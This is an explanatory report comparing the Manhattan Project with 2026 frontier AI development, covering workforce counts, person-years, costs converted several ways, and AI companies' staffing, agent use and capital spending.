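# The Manhattan Project and AI development compared: people, cost, pace and control

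## The two undertakings, and what is being compared

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Today's artificial intelligence (AI) is largely the work of a few big companies, which train computer models to write, program, reason and carry out tasks. Politicians, researchers and company heads often compare the two. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Some people in Washington want a government-led AI effort on the wartime model. People were calling for new Manhattan Projects before the AI boom, and *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) lists calls for projects on cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements.

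Comparisons of the Manhattan Project and AI development usually consider how many people were involved, how much money was spent, how long the work took, and how few people controlled it. The answers depend on what one counts as part of each undertaking.

### The bomb programme

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found that the nucleus had broken into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out how much energy the break released, and Frisch named the process fission. A splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. A controlled chain reaction yields heat and power, but an unchecked one could produce a huge explosion (Fehner and Gosling, 2012, *The Manhattan Project*).

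The news became public in January 1939. That August, Albert Einstein signed a letter, which the physicist Leo Szilard had helped to write, warning President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might be possible and that German physicists were working on uranium. Roosevelt set up an advisory committee, which first met on 21 October but achieved little for a long time. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes the committee as badly run and short of resources. When the British sent a report concluding that a bomb was feasible, the committee's head, Lyman Briggs, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, had to fly to the United States in the summer of 1941 to find out why nobody had replied. Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, acknowledges the poor management but thinks the senior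 science administrators held back because they understood how hard it would be to make the bomb's fuel.

The project received full backing in 1942. The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District in August, named after the location of its first offices in New York. On 17 September it chose Leslie Groves, an engineer officer whose earlier work included the Pentagon, to lead the project. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Groves and the MED*, he moved within two days to obtain a site in Tennessee whose purchase his predecessor had delayed, and secured a higher priority rating for materials. The project became a crash programme, a state effort that spends heavily and pursues several routes at once to save time. Nobody knew whether uranium or plutonium would give a usable bomb sooner, so Groves built plants for both.

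Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated uranium. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. Uranium-235, which can, makes up about 0.7%. The two are chemically identical, so the plants had to separate them by weight, a difference of three neutrons per atom. Groves's engineers began with rival methods and ended up running three of them in series. In Wellerstein's account, a thermal diffusion plant raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.72% to 0.86%. A second plant forced uranium gas through a barrier with extremely fine pores and raised the share to 23%, and a third used magnetic fields to raise it to an average of 84%.

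Hanford, on the Columbia River in Washington State, made plutonium on an industrial scale in three reactors. They used a self-sustaining chain reaction, which a team under Enrico Fermi had first achieved on 2 December 1942 in a pile of graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago. When uranium-238 captures a neutron, it decays first into neptunium and then into plutonium. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists could separate them without having to sort near-identical atoms.

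Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed and assembled the bombs under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The uranium bomb fired one piece of uranium into another down a gun barrel. Plutonium would have fizzled in such a gun because impurities would have set off the reaction too early, so the laboratory turned to implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it from all sides. The method was uncertain enough to need a test, and on 16 July 1945 the laboratory exploded a device containing about 13½ pounds of plutonium in the New Mexico desert.

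These were the three main sites among several hundred. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Manhattan Project* (2017) mentions laboratories in Canada and a Monsanto operation in Dayton, Ohio, that purified polonium for the device that starts the reaction. American aircraft dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, more than 200,000 people had died as a direct result by the end of the year. Japan surrendered on 14 August.

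### How companies make frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given date, and the work of making them. A model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Making a model mostly means finding good values for these weights.

Staff start by testing research ideas on small models. They might try a different arrangement of the network, a cleaner collection of text, or a better rule for adjusting the weights. Many ideas fail. Those that work go into a bigger model, which requires tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, Google designs its own, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. The chips sit in data centres, which are warehouses with very large supplies of electricity and cooling. Some companies build their own data centres and others rent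 them.

Thousands of chips then work together for weeks or months on the training run. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and a program adjusts the weights slightly to make the true continuation more likely. This process repeats over trillions of words. The computing capacity used to train and run models is called compute, and engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

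After this run, a model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. In further training, people write good answers for it to imitate or rate the answers it gives, and it trains on problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The company tests the model for ability and danger before releasing it. It can offer the model as a chat service, sell access to it for use in other firms' software, or publish the weights so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Every answer also takes compute, so one data centre may both train new models and serve customers with old ones.

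In late 2026 the leading American AI developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and xAI also develop AI models. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and many of them publish their models' weights. These firms compete commercially, and some say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as able as people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

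### What a historical analogy does

Someone who argues by analogy matches the parts of a well-understood case, which philosophers call the source, to the parts of a less familiar one, the target, and concludes that the target shares some further feature of the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sorts the points of comparison into known similarities, known differences, points on which nobody yet knows whether the target resembles the source, and the one such point that the argument is about.

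Its example of a feeble analogy comes from the philosopher Thomas Reid, who observed in 1785 that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded, cautiously, that they might have living creatures too. The similarities were real, but he had no good reason to think that moons or rotation make a planet fit for life, so even in the Earth's case he had no link from the shared features to the inferred one. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, makes a related point from psychology, that an analogy carries over a system of relations and people prefer systems held together by causal or similar links. Even then, the result is only a candidate inference, which somebody has to check against what is known of the target.

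In this comparison, the bomb programme is the source and frontier AI is the target. The similarities Hatz records include that both technologies can do great good and great harm, that the harm could reach whole societies, and that great powers compete over both. Critics raise at least as many differences. Nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, non-state actors do much of the research, and there is more disagreement about the risks. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful. Counting similarities and differences does little to show whether a particular inference holds. For example, the inference that a government could speed up AGI by spending heavily, as the American government sped up the bomb, requires that money was what sped up the bomb and that it can do the same for AI. Most of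 the similarities and differences have no bearing on those two claims.

Similarity in size is an even weaker guide to how dangerous a technology is or how the work on it will turn out. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about 1.2 times as much on small arms during the war, excluding ammunition, as it did on the bomb programme. Anyone who reasoned from spending alone would have expected the atomic bomb to matter about as much as the Army's rifles and pistols. Likewise, even if AI companies turn out to spend several Manhattan Projects a year, people have to argue on other grounds about whether AGI is near or dangerous.

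### Where to draw the lines

Size does bear on other questions, such as whether a state could afford to take over the work or how many people would have to keep a secret. But the size of either undertaking depends heavily on what one counts as part of it.

Ord points out that writers sometimes use "Manhattan Project" for the whole American effort to build the bomb and sometimes for only its last three years. It is clearer to call the whole effort, from January 1939 to August 1945, the bomb programme, and to keep "Manhattan Project" for the part that began in September 1942. Wellerstein thinks the distinction matters because extending the name back to the first fission research hides the change of direction in late 1942. He adds that officials sometimes had an interest in stressing continuity, because the early work, which was motivated by fear of a Nazi bomb, was easier to defend than the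 later stages.

The size of the Manhattan Project also depends on which work is counted. Wellerstein estimates that Los Alamos, the part most people picture, accounted for 4% of the cost, and Oak Ridge and Hanford for around 80%. Ord also includes refitting the bombers and training their crews, which the Manhattan District did not run. The usual employment figures omit the subcontractors' workers who supplied raw materials, though Wellerstein thinks they probably outnumbered the direct staff.

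The AI side can be one training run, one company, the leading companies together, or the whole industry with its chip plants and builders. A fair comparison takes both sides at the same layer, comparing designers with designers, plants with plants, or one whole undertaking with the other. But people and money can fall in different layers. An AI company employs few of the workers who build its data centres, but its spending covers their wages. People and money therefore have to be matched separately, roughly as follows.

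| AI side | Nearest match for people | Nearest match for money |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | The team behind one bomb design at Los Alamos | The cost of running the plants long enough to fuel one bomb, without the cost of building them |
| One company | Los Alamos and the university laboratories | The laboratories and the plants together |
| The leading companies together | The same laboratories, with the caution that rival companies repeat one another's work | The whole Manhattan Project |
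| The whole industry, with chip plants and builders | The whole Manhattan Project, with its builders, plant operators and outside suppliers | The whole Manhattan Project, including what it paid those suppliers |

None of these matches is exact. In the last row, an AI company's spending on chips is also the chip maker's revenue, so adding the two firms' figures counts the same dollars twice.

Comparing part of one undertaking with the whole of the other can produce nearly any result. The bomb project looks small if Los Alamos alone is compared with the entire AI industry, while AI looks modest if one training run is compared with everything Groves built. Such comparisons survive partly because each figure may be accurate.

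Serving users has no counterpart in the bomb programme. AI companies run their models for hundreds of millions of people, and a good share of their staff and chips goes to this work. The bomb programme had a single customer, and by the summer of 1945 it had just managed to produce three bombs. An AI total that includes serving users therefore covers running a business, which the bomb programme never did, as well as research and building.

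## How many people

Published counts of the people behind the atomic bomb run from a few hundred to more than 600,000. Most are defensible because they measure different things. Peak employment is the number of people at work in the busiest month. Cumulative employment is the number who worked on a project at any time. A person-year is one person's work for one year, so two people who each stay six months make up one. Some counts cover scientists and leave out nearly all other workers.

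Counting the people who work on frontier AI involves the same choices, but it is further complicated because much of the work happens outside the AI companies and software now does some of what their staff used to do.

### Peak and cumulative employment

The usual figure for the Manhattan Project, about 125,000 people, is a peak. It comes from a once-secret personnel history that the Manhattan District wrote after the war. In June 1944 the District's contractors had 125,310 employees, 84,547 of them in construction and 40,763 in operations and research. Construction had peaked at about 90,000 people in April. As builders left and operators moved into the finished plants, operations and research grew to 68,928 people in May 1945. Wellerstein (2013) notes in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that the project existed mostly on paper in late 1942 and grew to its peak in 22 months.

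Many more people worked on the Manhattan Project than were ever employed on it at once. At Hanford, an average of 20% of construction workers left each month between April and June 1944. At Oak Ridge, 17% of construction workers left each month that spring. Turnover was lower among operators at Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant, at 6.6% a month in early 1945. Three construction workers at Hanford resigned for every one the contractor dismissed. Illness was the most common reason for resigning (26%), and the Manhattan District attributed a quarter of those illnesses to dust. Most of the workers dismissed had been absent too often.

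Pay mattered more at Hanford than workers' stated reasons for leaving suggest. Only 2% of those who resigned cited wages. In August 1943 DuPont, the company building the site, cut the working week from 58 hours to 48 against Groves's advice, and electricians, steamfitters and other scarce tradesmen began leaving faster. Groves ordered a 54-hour week in September, and turnover fell while recruitment picked up, because longer hours meant more take-home pay. The District could not appeal to workers by telling them what they were building, but it could deter them from leaving. Anyone who left while still needed did not get the certificate that a new employer would ask for, which in theory kept them out of work for sixty days.

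Wellerstein starts his estimate of cumulative employment with another chart in the District's history, which shows hires and departures. He has no exact figure for total hires, but he reads off the chart that the contractors had made about 610,000 by the end of 1946. To estimate how many of those hires came before the war ended, he combines the monthly employment figures with an assumed turnover of about 17% a month.

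Total hires equal final employment plus all departures. If the same share of the workforce leaves every month, departures equal that share multiplied by the sum of the monthly employment figures. Ord's total for the war years and the District's table for the months after bring that sum to about 3.36 million by November 1946. At 17 per cent a month, there would have been about 571,000 departures. Adding the 41,060 people still employed that December gives about 612,000 hires, very close to the graph's figure.

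Wellerstein then subtracts the people hired after August 1945, which leaves about 485,000. He rounds this to half a million. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives more than 500,000 people over five years.

Applying one turnover rate to the whole period is a crude assumption. The 20%, 17% and 6.6% rates each cover only three months at one site, but Wellerstein treats them as averages over the District's whole life. He told a reader that he chose 17% because it gave the closest fit to total hires. He also told the reader that turnover among Oak Ridge's construction workers reached about 42% in late November 1945. Construction employment across the District fell by 29% that month, which means many of the workers who left were not replaced.

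Subtracting 125,000 hires for the post-war months roughly amounts to assuming that the District kept hiring 17% of its workforce every month while it shrank from 88,393 employees to 41,060. If instead 17% left each month and the District replaced only some of them, it made about 90,000 hires in that time, and the wartime total rises to about 520,000.

Repeat hires, however, lower the estimate of how many people worked on the project, because a contractor could hire someone who had already worked on it. The District encouraged this by running exit interview offices from August 1943, where staff tried to persuade good workers to return to their jobs or sent them to another contractor on the same site. Many construction workers also later took jobs running and maintaining the plants. Wellerstein says some people may have been counted twice, but he has no figure for how many. Half a million is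 therefore a fairly solid estimate of wartime hires, but the number of separate people was probably lower.

The comparison with the Soviet effort also depends on whether the American workforce is counted at its peak or cumulatively. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet bomb took about 600,000 people, nearly five times the American peak but only about a quarter more than his American cumulative total. As shares of each country's population, the Soviet figure and the American cumulative total are almost identical, at about 0.35%. He does not say whether the Soviet figure is a peak or a cumulative total, so the match may be a coincidence.

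### Person-years

Cumulative employment counts someone who stayed a week the same as someone who stayed three years. When ordinary recruiting left Hanford and Oak Ridge 2,500 electricians short, Groves, the War Department and the electricians' union arranged to borrow men from other employers for ninety days each. Borrowing 2,500 men this way would add 2,500 to cumulative employment but only about 600 person-years of work.

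Ord estimates that the whole Manhattan Project took around 220,000 person-years of labour. Wellerstein puts the total number of people employed at 485,000, so the average hire stayed between five and six months. Over three years, 220,000 person-years is an average of about 73,000 people at work, or 0.11% of the American labour force. Person-years are the best measure of how much labour the bomb took away from other uses. Cumulative employment is more useful for questions about secrecy, since people who leave still know what they saw.

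Ord also estimates that construction took about two thirds of the person-years. The District's own table suggests a somewhat lower share. Operations and research account for about 80,000 person-years between April 1944 and August 1945 alone, more than a third of the 220,000 total. Construction therefore took at most 63%, and probably less, because some operators and researchers were at work before April 1944. Even so, most of the labour went into building plants, and much of the rest into running them.

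### Scientists

Nobody took a careful census of the project's scientists. Ord cites an Atomic Heritage Foundation estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 across the country, with a third to a half of them at Los Alamos. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Who Built the Atomic Bomb?* (2014) refers to "hundreds" of physicists, mathematicians and engineers, including over a hundred recent refugees from the Nazis. Both figures could be right if the smaller one covers the people who designed and tested the weapon and the larger one also includes chemists, plant engineers and junior laboratory staff.

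Ord's range implies 2,000 to 5,000 scientists at Los Alamos. That is hard to reconcile with the District's employment chart, on which Wellerstein finds at most a couple of thousand people for Los Alamos and its associated work, including cooks and clerks. Soldiers explain part of the gap, because the chart covers only contractors' employees. By the time of the Hiroshima bombing, the District had individually selected more than 3,600 scientific and technical servicemen for its various sites. It had also allotted up to 3,956 officers and enlisted personnel to the detachment at Santa Fe, its name for the Los Alamos operation, though many of those soldiers were not scientists. On any of these figures, Los Alamos had a few thousand people.

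These few thousand people had bargaining power that the builders lacked. The District thought many of the salaries scientists asked for were unjustified but agreed to them because the project could not succeed without them. Still, only a small share of the money went to science.

### Staff at the AI companies

Anthropic has published more about its workforce than any other leading AI company because it has filed to sell shares to the public. Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, cites those filings for a headcount of 5,300 in September 2026, up from fewer than 1,000 at the end of 2024. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) gives roughly 2,300 for the end of 2025. If headcount grew steadily between those dates, Anthropic's staff worked about 4,500 person-years over the 21 months.

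Very few Anthropic employees leave. Andrew Benson, whose firm tracks shareholdings in private companies, attributes this to the fortunes they would give up, and about 5,100 of the 5,300 hold shares worth more than a million dollars. The number of people who have ever worked at Anthropic must therefore be close to its current headcount, whereas the Manhattan Project employed about four times as many people in total as it did at its peak. Comparing Anthropic's 5,300 with the half million who worked on the Manhattan Project would exaggerate the difference.

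OpenAI's numbers are less certain. Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff and planned to reach about 8,000, citing a *Financial Times* story that relied on two unnamed people. Palazzolo's organisation chart, *OpenAI*, last updated in July, still gave roughly 4,500. Either the hiring had hardly begun or the chart used an old figure. On these counts, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 9,800 people, and would have about 13,300 if OpenAI met its target and Anthropic stayed the same size.

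Only some of these people make models. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* describes an Anthropic report in which technical employees make up 56% of the company's workforce, down from 61% a year earlier because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. That would be about 3,000 people. At the same proportion, OpenAI would have about 2,500, though this is only a guess. "Technical" covers people who build products as well as researchers, so the number who work directly on training frontier models must be smaller.

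Google's AI workforce is harder to count. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, is part of Alphabet, whose total headcount also includes people working on search, advertising and phones. Counting only the laboratory would leave out people who design chips and run data centres for Google's AI, and who should be included. OpenAI and Anthropic largely buy that work from other firms. Meta raises the same problem.

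As at Los Alamos, people with scarce skills are expensive. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* divides Anthropic's quarterly personnel costs by its staff and gets more than $107,000 per person per month. Nearly two thirds of that is stock, and the total also includes bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, so salaries are much lower.

### Chip plants, building sites and data labellers

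Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built or ran plants. Their counterparts in AI build data centres and chip plants, make chips and keep the machines running, and hardly any of them work for an AI company. Counting them would require a rule for dividing workers between AI and everything else.

A TSMC engineer may work on chips for data centres and for phones in the same plant. One could divide staff between the two by share of chips sold, revenue or factory time, and each rule would give a different number. Construction workers are hard to count because of turnover, the problem Wellerstein found at Hanford. An electrician may spend four months on a data centre and then move to a hospital, so a count of everyone who worked at the site would be much larger than a count on any one day. Adding together the peak headcounts at different sites would count some people twice.

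Data labellers, as the people who write and grade example answers for AI training are often called, mostly work for outside contractors. Many do it part-time or for a few weeks. The number of workers registered on a platform is therefore closer to the total number of people the Manhattan District hired than to the number it employed in a given month. Person-years would be a much better measure.

The bomb project also relied on subcontractors' workers, whom its usual totals leave out. One reader of Wellerstein's post thought that counting food suppliers, housekeepers and transport workers as well could justify a figure of 10% of the American workforce, but he offered no count. The same reasoning would expand AI's total to include, for example, the farmers who grow food for TSMC's employees.

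### The two workforces side by side

The table uses an American population of 138.4 million for 1944 and about 340 million for 2026. The AI shares are slightly too high because they count all staff as living in the United States. "No firm total" marks layers where any number would depend on the rules of division above.

| Layer | Bomb programme | Share of US population | Frontier AI, 2026 | Share of US population |
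|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists or technical staff | 6,000–10,000 over the whole project (estimate) | 0.004–0.007% | About 5,500 at OpenAI and Anthropic (estimate; Google DeepMind missing) | 0.002% |
| Everyone at the laboratories or companies | A few thousand at Los Alamos (university laboratories missing) | Roughly 0.003% | About 9,800 at OpenAI and Anthropic (Google DeepMind missing) | 0.003% |
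| Plant operators | 68,928 in May 1945, including researchers | 0.05% | Chip-plant and data-centre staff: no firm total | Unknown |
| Builders | About 90,000 in April 1944 | 0.07% | Data-centre and chip-plant builders: no firm total | Unknown |
| Outside suppliers | Not in the usual totals | Unknown | Data labellers and parts makers: no firm total | Unknown |
| All direct staff at the peak | 125,310 in June 1944, without soldiers | 0.09% | No firm total; the same share would be about 310,000 | Unknown |
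| Everyone who passed through | About 485,000 to August 1945 (estimate) | 0.35% | Anthropic alone: somewhat above 5,300 | 0.002% |
| Person-years | About 220,000 (estimate) | Does not apply | Anthropic alone: about 4,500 since the end of 2024 (estimate) | Does not apply |

The top row supports the claim that a few thousand people are building AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have perhaps 5,500 technical staff between them, and many of these duplicate each other's work because the companies are rivals. A single company can do it with fewer people, since Anthropic was already making frontier models at the end of 2025, when it had 2,300 employees in total. Los Alamos and the university laboratories, the equivalent part of the bomb programme, were together about the same size as the two companies' technical staff.

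The opposite claim, that AI employs far more people than the Manhattan Project did, depends on the rows without totals. OpenAI and Anthropic together employ about 115,000 fewer people than the project did at its peak in June 1944. Other AI developers, chip plants, data-centre sites and labelling firms around the world could plausibly make up the difference. But a count that includes AI's suppliers should also include the Manhattan Project's, and the number of people who worked for those is unknown, so headcounts at the AI companies can't show that AI employs far more people.

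The claim is even harder to sustain when the workforce is measured as a share of population. The United States has about two and a half times as many people as it had in 1944, so AI would have to employ about 310,000 Americans to match the Manhattan Project's peak share. Many of the workers in question live in Taiwan and elsewhere, and a count that includes them should be compared with the world's population. The same share of eight billion people is more than seven million. AI may well employ more people than the Manhattan Project did but a much smaller share of the workforce it draws on.

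### When AI does part of the work

In 1944 the number of people at a Manhattan Project site was a reasonable guide to how much work was done there. Headcount is a less reliable guide at an AI company in 2026, because staff hand tasks to AI agents, models that carry out a series of steps on a computer, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. According to Anthropic's workforce report, in March 2026 agents at the company began to work more hours than people did. By August they were working about six times as many hours as the employees who directed them, and 19 times as many in the research organisations.

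If an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of a person's, and every employee directed agents at that rate, the agents would have added the equivalent of about 32,000 staff to Anthropic's 5,300. The combined workforce would be more than half the size of the one running the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories in May 1945. But agent hours are a poor measure of labour, because several agents may try the same problem so that a person can keep the best result, and hours spent on mistakes are counted too.

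Output per employee is a better test, but it doesn't give a single conversion rate either. Between December 2025 and May 2026, code changes per engineer at Anthropic rose about fivefold. Contracts handled per legal employee roughly tripled, deals per salesperson rose by 70%, and hires per recruiter rose by 40%. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports even larger figures for code from the company's share filing. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026, and the average engineer produced more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

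Anthropic would not necessarily have needed 45 times as many engineers without AI. More code does not always mean more progress, and when work is easier, people do things they would otherwise have skipped. One sales representative, for example, used AI to build a custom dashboard in three to four hours. Without AI, the company would probably not have hired a programmer to build it.

The workforce report also compared 192 engineers who started using coding agents with 74 who did not, and found that the users' code output rose sharply. This is better evidence than a company-wide average, because hiring and new products affected both groups. But the engineers who started using agents may have been the ones whose work suited agents best.

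Hiring is more direct evidence of whether AI is replacing people. About a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they were hiring less because of AI. The junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. But the number of technical staff kept growing, and total headcount more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026. So far AI has changed whom Anthropic hires and has probably slowed some hiring, though nobody knows how many people the company would have hired without Claude.

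All these figures call for caution because Anthropic measured them itself and published them while preparing to sell shares to investors, who like companies that can grow without hiring in proportion. Anthropic also states in its filing that the value of its internal use of Claude passed its monthly personnel costs in April 2026. That comparison values Claude at the price customers pay, which may differ from what the computing costs Anthropic, and it excludes stock, the largest part of personnel costs. The company also warns that using AI to build the next generation of AI could be a considerable safety risk if it speeds up progress.

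People still decide what the agents work on and review what they produce, and according to the filing, engineers are spending more of their time on this. Doing it well takes experience. Anthropic's research on its own employees found that staff now ask Claude questions they once asked colleagues, and some reported fewer chances to mentor or be mentored. If the company also hires fewer junior staff, it may later have too few people who can tell when an agent has gone wrong.

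## How much money

Money is easier to compare than headcount in one respect, because an AI company's spending covers the outside workers its headcount leaves out. But a dollar bought far more in 1944 than it does now, and the American economy was far smaller. Four American technology companies will spend the equivalent of three to 21 Manhattan Projects in 2026, depending on how one converts the old dollars.

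### What the bomb cost at the time

Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history, *The New World* (1962), puts spending on the bomb at $16 million in 1942, $345 million in 1943, $939 million in 1944 and $610 million in 1945. Ord calculates that the three years of full backing cost more than 100 times as much as the previous three, which cost about $15 million.

Totals of $1.8 billion, $2.0 billion and $2.2 billion are all in use, mainly because they cover spending up to different dates. Ord's total of $1.83 billion runs to the end of August 1945. It includes $76 million that the Air Force spent on the bombers and their crews, so the Manhattan District itself had spent about $1.75 billion by then. The District kept paying its contractors after Japan surrendered. Hewlett and Anderson's figures for four years add up to $1.91 billion, and the Air Force's costs bring that to $1.99 billion,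 which fits Wellerstein's "some $2 billion". Two billion was also a convenient round number, and by Szilard's account the politician James Byrnes was already using it before the bombs fell. The $2.2 billion total appears to include 1946 as well, the District's last year before a civilian commission took over the plants. The best figure for the cost of getting the first bombs is $1.83 billion.

About two thirds of the money went on building plants and a third on running them. Oak Ridge took 60% of the total. Its gaseous diffusion plant, which forced uranium gas through a porous barrier, accounted for 26% of all spending, its magnetic separation plant for 24%, and its thermal diffusion plant for 1%. Hanford took 20%. Ord estimates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. These percentages come from accounts that run to December 1945,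 which slightly inflates the share for running costs.

Los Alamos accounted for 4% of the project's cost, and research elsewhere for another 4%. All the scientific work together therefore came to about 8%, only twice the Air Force's share. Ord warns against concluding that the science was the easy part. Top physicists were scarce, and no country could have hired many more of them during the war at any price.

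### Three ways to convert the cost

Adjusting for consumer prices, the most familiar method, makes $1.83 billion equivalent to between $34 billion and $41 billion in 2026. The higher figure starts with Ord's conversion of $1.83 billion to about $30 billion in 2016 dollars and adds the rise in prices since then, a little under 40%. Ord's conversion looks high, though. The American consumer price index averaged 17.6 in 1944 and 240 in 2016, which would make the 2016 figure about $25 billion. The index is now roughly 330, which gives the lower figure of about $34 billion.

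Adjusting the Manhattan Project's cost for consumer prices shows how large it would be in today's money. Amazon, for example, plans capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips) of $220 billion in 2026, and about two months of that budget would cover the whole project. But this adjustment is a poor measure of how hard it was for the United States to pay at the time, because the country now produces far more than it did in 1944.

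Spending as a share of GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a given period, measures that burden better. Ord puts the bomb programme's spending in 1944, its most expensive year, at about 0.4% of American GDP. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, for the research organisation Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated that this share is equivalent to about $122 billion a year. They put the Apollo moon programme's peak at 0.8% of GDP, equivalent to about $244 billion a year, and used that sum to work out how much compute a national AI project could buy.

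The economy has grown since they wrote. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) equates $581 billion with 1.8% of American GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. The government would now have to spend about $128 billion a year, or 0.4% of GDP, to match the Manhattan Project's share of GDP in 1944.

The third conversion expresses the whole $1.83 billion as a share of one year's GDP. Ord gets 0.75%, or about $240 billion today. This measures the total output the country gave up to get the bomb, and it is nearly twice the peak-year figure because only 51% of the spending came in 1944.

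The cost was small for a government already at war, which none of the conversions shows. Ord puts American spending on the war at $296 billion, or about $200 million a day over four years, so the bomb programme cost about as much as nine days of war. The United States spent three times as much on tanks as on the bomb, and nearly three times as much on clothing. The programme fit inside an already enormous military budget, whereas a government that spent $128 billion a year on AI in peacetime would have to find the money elsewhere.

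### What companies are spending on AI

The most common measure of AI spending is the capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers. In January 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend at least $640 billion that year. By July they expected to spend $720 billion to $745 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the range at $720 billion to $740 billion as of late October, after Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. At that rate, they take under two months to spend the same share of annual GDP as the Manhattan Project did in its peak year.

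These companies buy much of the computing capacity that other companies' models run on. OpenAI and Anthropic could not easily borrow enough to build data centres on this scale, so they rent from companies with stronger credit.

The hyperscalers' spending is an imperfect measure of American AI investment. It includes data centres abroad and purchases that have nothing to do with AI, and it leaves out private companies and most foreign ones. Goldman Sachs tried to correct for this. Its economists subtracted what each hyperscaler spent in 2022, on the assumption that nearly all the growth since then went into AI. They then added spending by other companies in the United States and abroad, and used the locations of announced projects to work out where the investment takes place. Their estimate for 2026 is $1 trillion worldwide, of which $581 billion is in the United States. Analysts' consensus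 forecast for the hyperscalers, $794 billion, is about $200 billion below the worldwide estimate and about $200 billion above the American one.

Epoch AI gets a much lower American figure from official statistics. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) puts AI-related investment at about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. The figure combines data-centre construction, networking equipment and computer purchases above their 2015–2022 trend.

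The gap between 0.8% and 1.8% comes partly from timing, because spending rose steeply during the year and Goldman Sachs forecasts the full year. It also comes partly from method. Goldman Sachs starts from what companies report and has to estimate how much of it is for AI and how much is spent in the United States, while Epoch AI starts from purchases inside the country and has to estimate how many of the computers are for AI. Goldman Sachs checked its total against government data and against companies' profits and got similar results, but it concedes that some of its assumptions are hard to verify. It is safest to say that AI investment in 2026 is between 0.8% and 1.8% of American GDP, and probably nearer the top of that range by the end of the year.

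*Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution by Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), gives the highest projection in circulation. It estimates that American data centres will require $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. Van Nieuwerburgh multiplies a cost of about $41 billion per gigawatt, two thirds of it for computing equipment, by the 183 gigawatts of capacity he expects developers to build by the end of 2032. He also counts early spending on another 118 gigawatts due later.

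The result depends heavily on how many of those projects go ahead. In his first draft, in March, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated $8.2 trillion and 2.8% of GDP a year, using the same cost per gigawatt. His average rose by nearly a third in six months because he counted more construction. Developers may cancel or delay some of it if they run short of electricity, customers or credit.

Van Nieuwerburgh and Goldman Sachs also disagree about how unusual the boom is. He projects that AI will take a larger share of GDP than any earlier American infrastructure boom, including the railroads, which averaged a little over 2% a year in the late nineteenth century. Goldman Sachs expects 2.8% in 2028 and considers that normal, since earlier technologies reached between 2% and 5% of GDP in their peak years. Much of the disagreement arises because Van Nieuwerburgh compares long-run averages, while Goldman Sachs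 looks at peak years, when the share is always higher.

### How many Manhattan Projects

The table divides three measures of AI spending in 2026 by the bomb programme's cost under each conversion. For the four companies, it uses $730 billion, the middle of the latest range. Juniewicz's figure of 0.8% of GDP would be about $256 billion if spending continued at the first quarter's rate for a year.

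| Bomb programme's cost | In 2026 dollars | Four companies worldwide, $730bn | US AI investment (Goldman Sachs), $581bn | US AI investment (Juniewicz), $256bn a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme, at consumer prices | $34–41bn | 18–21 times | 14–17 times | 6–8 times |
| Peak year, as a share of GDP | $128bn | 5.7 times | 4.5 times | 2 times |
| Whole programme, as a share of one year's GDP | $240bn | 3 times | 2.4 times | 1.1 times |

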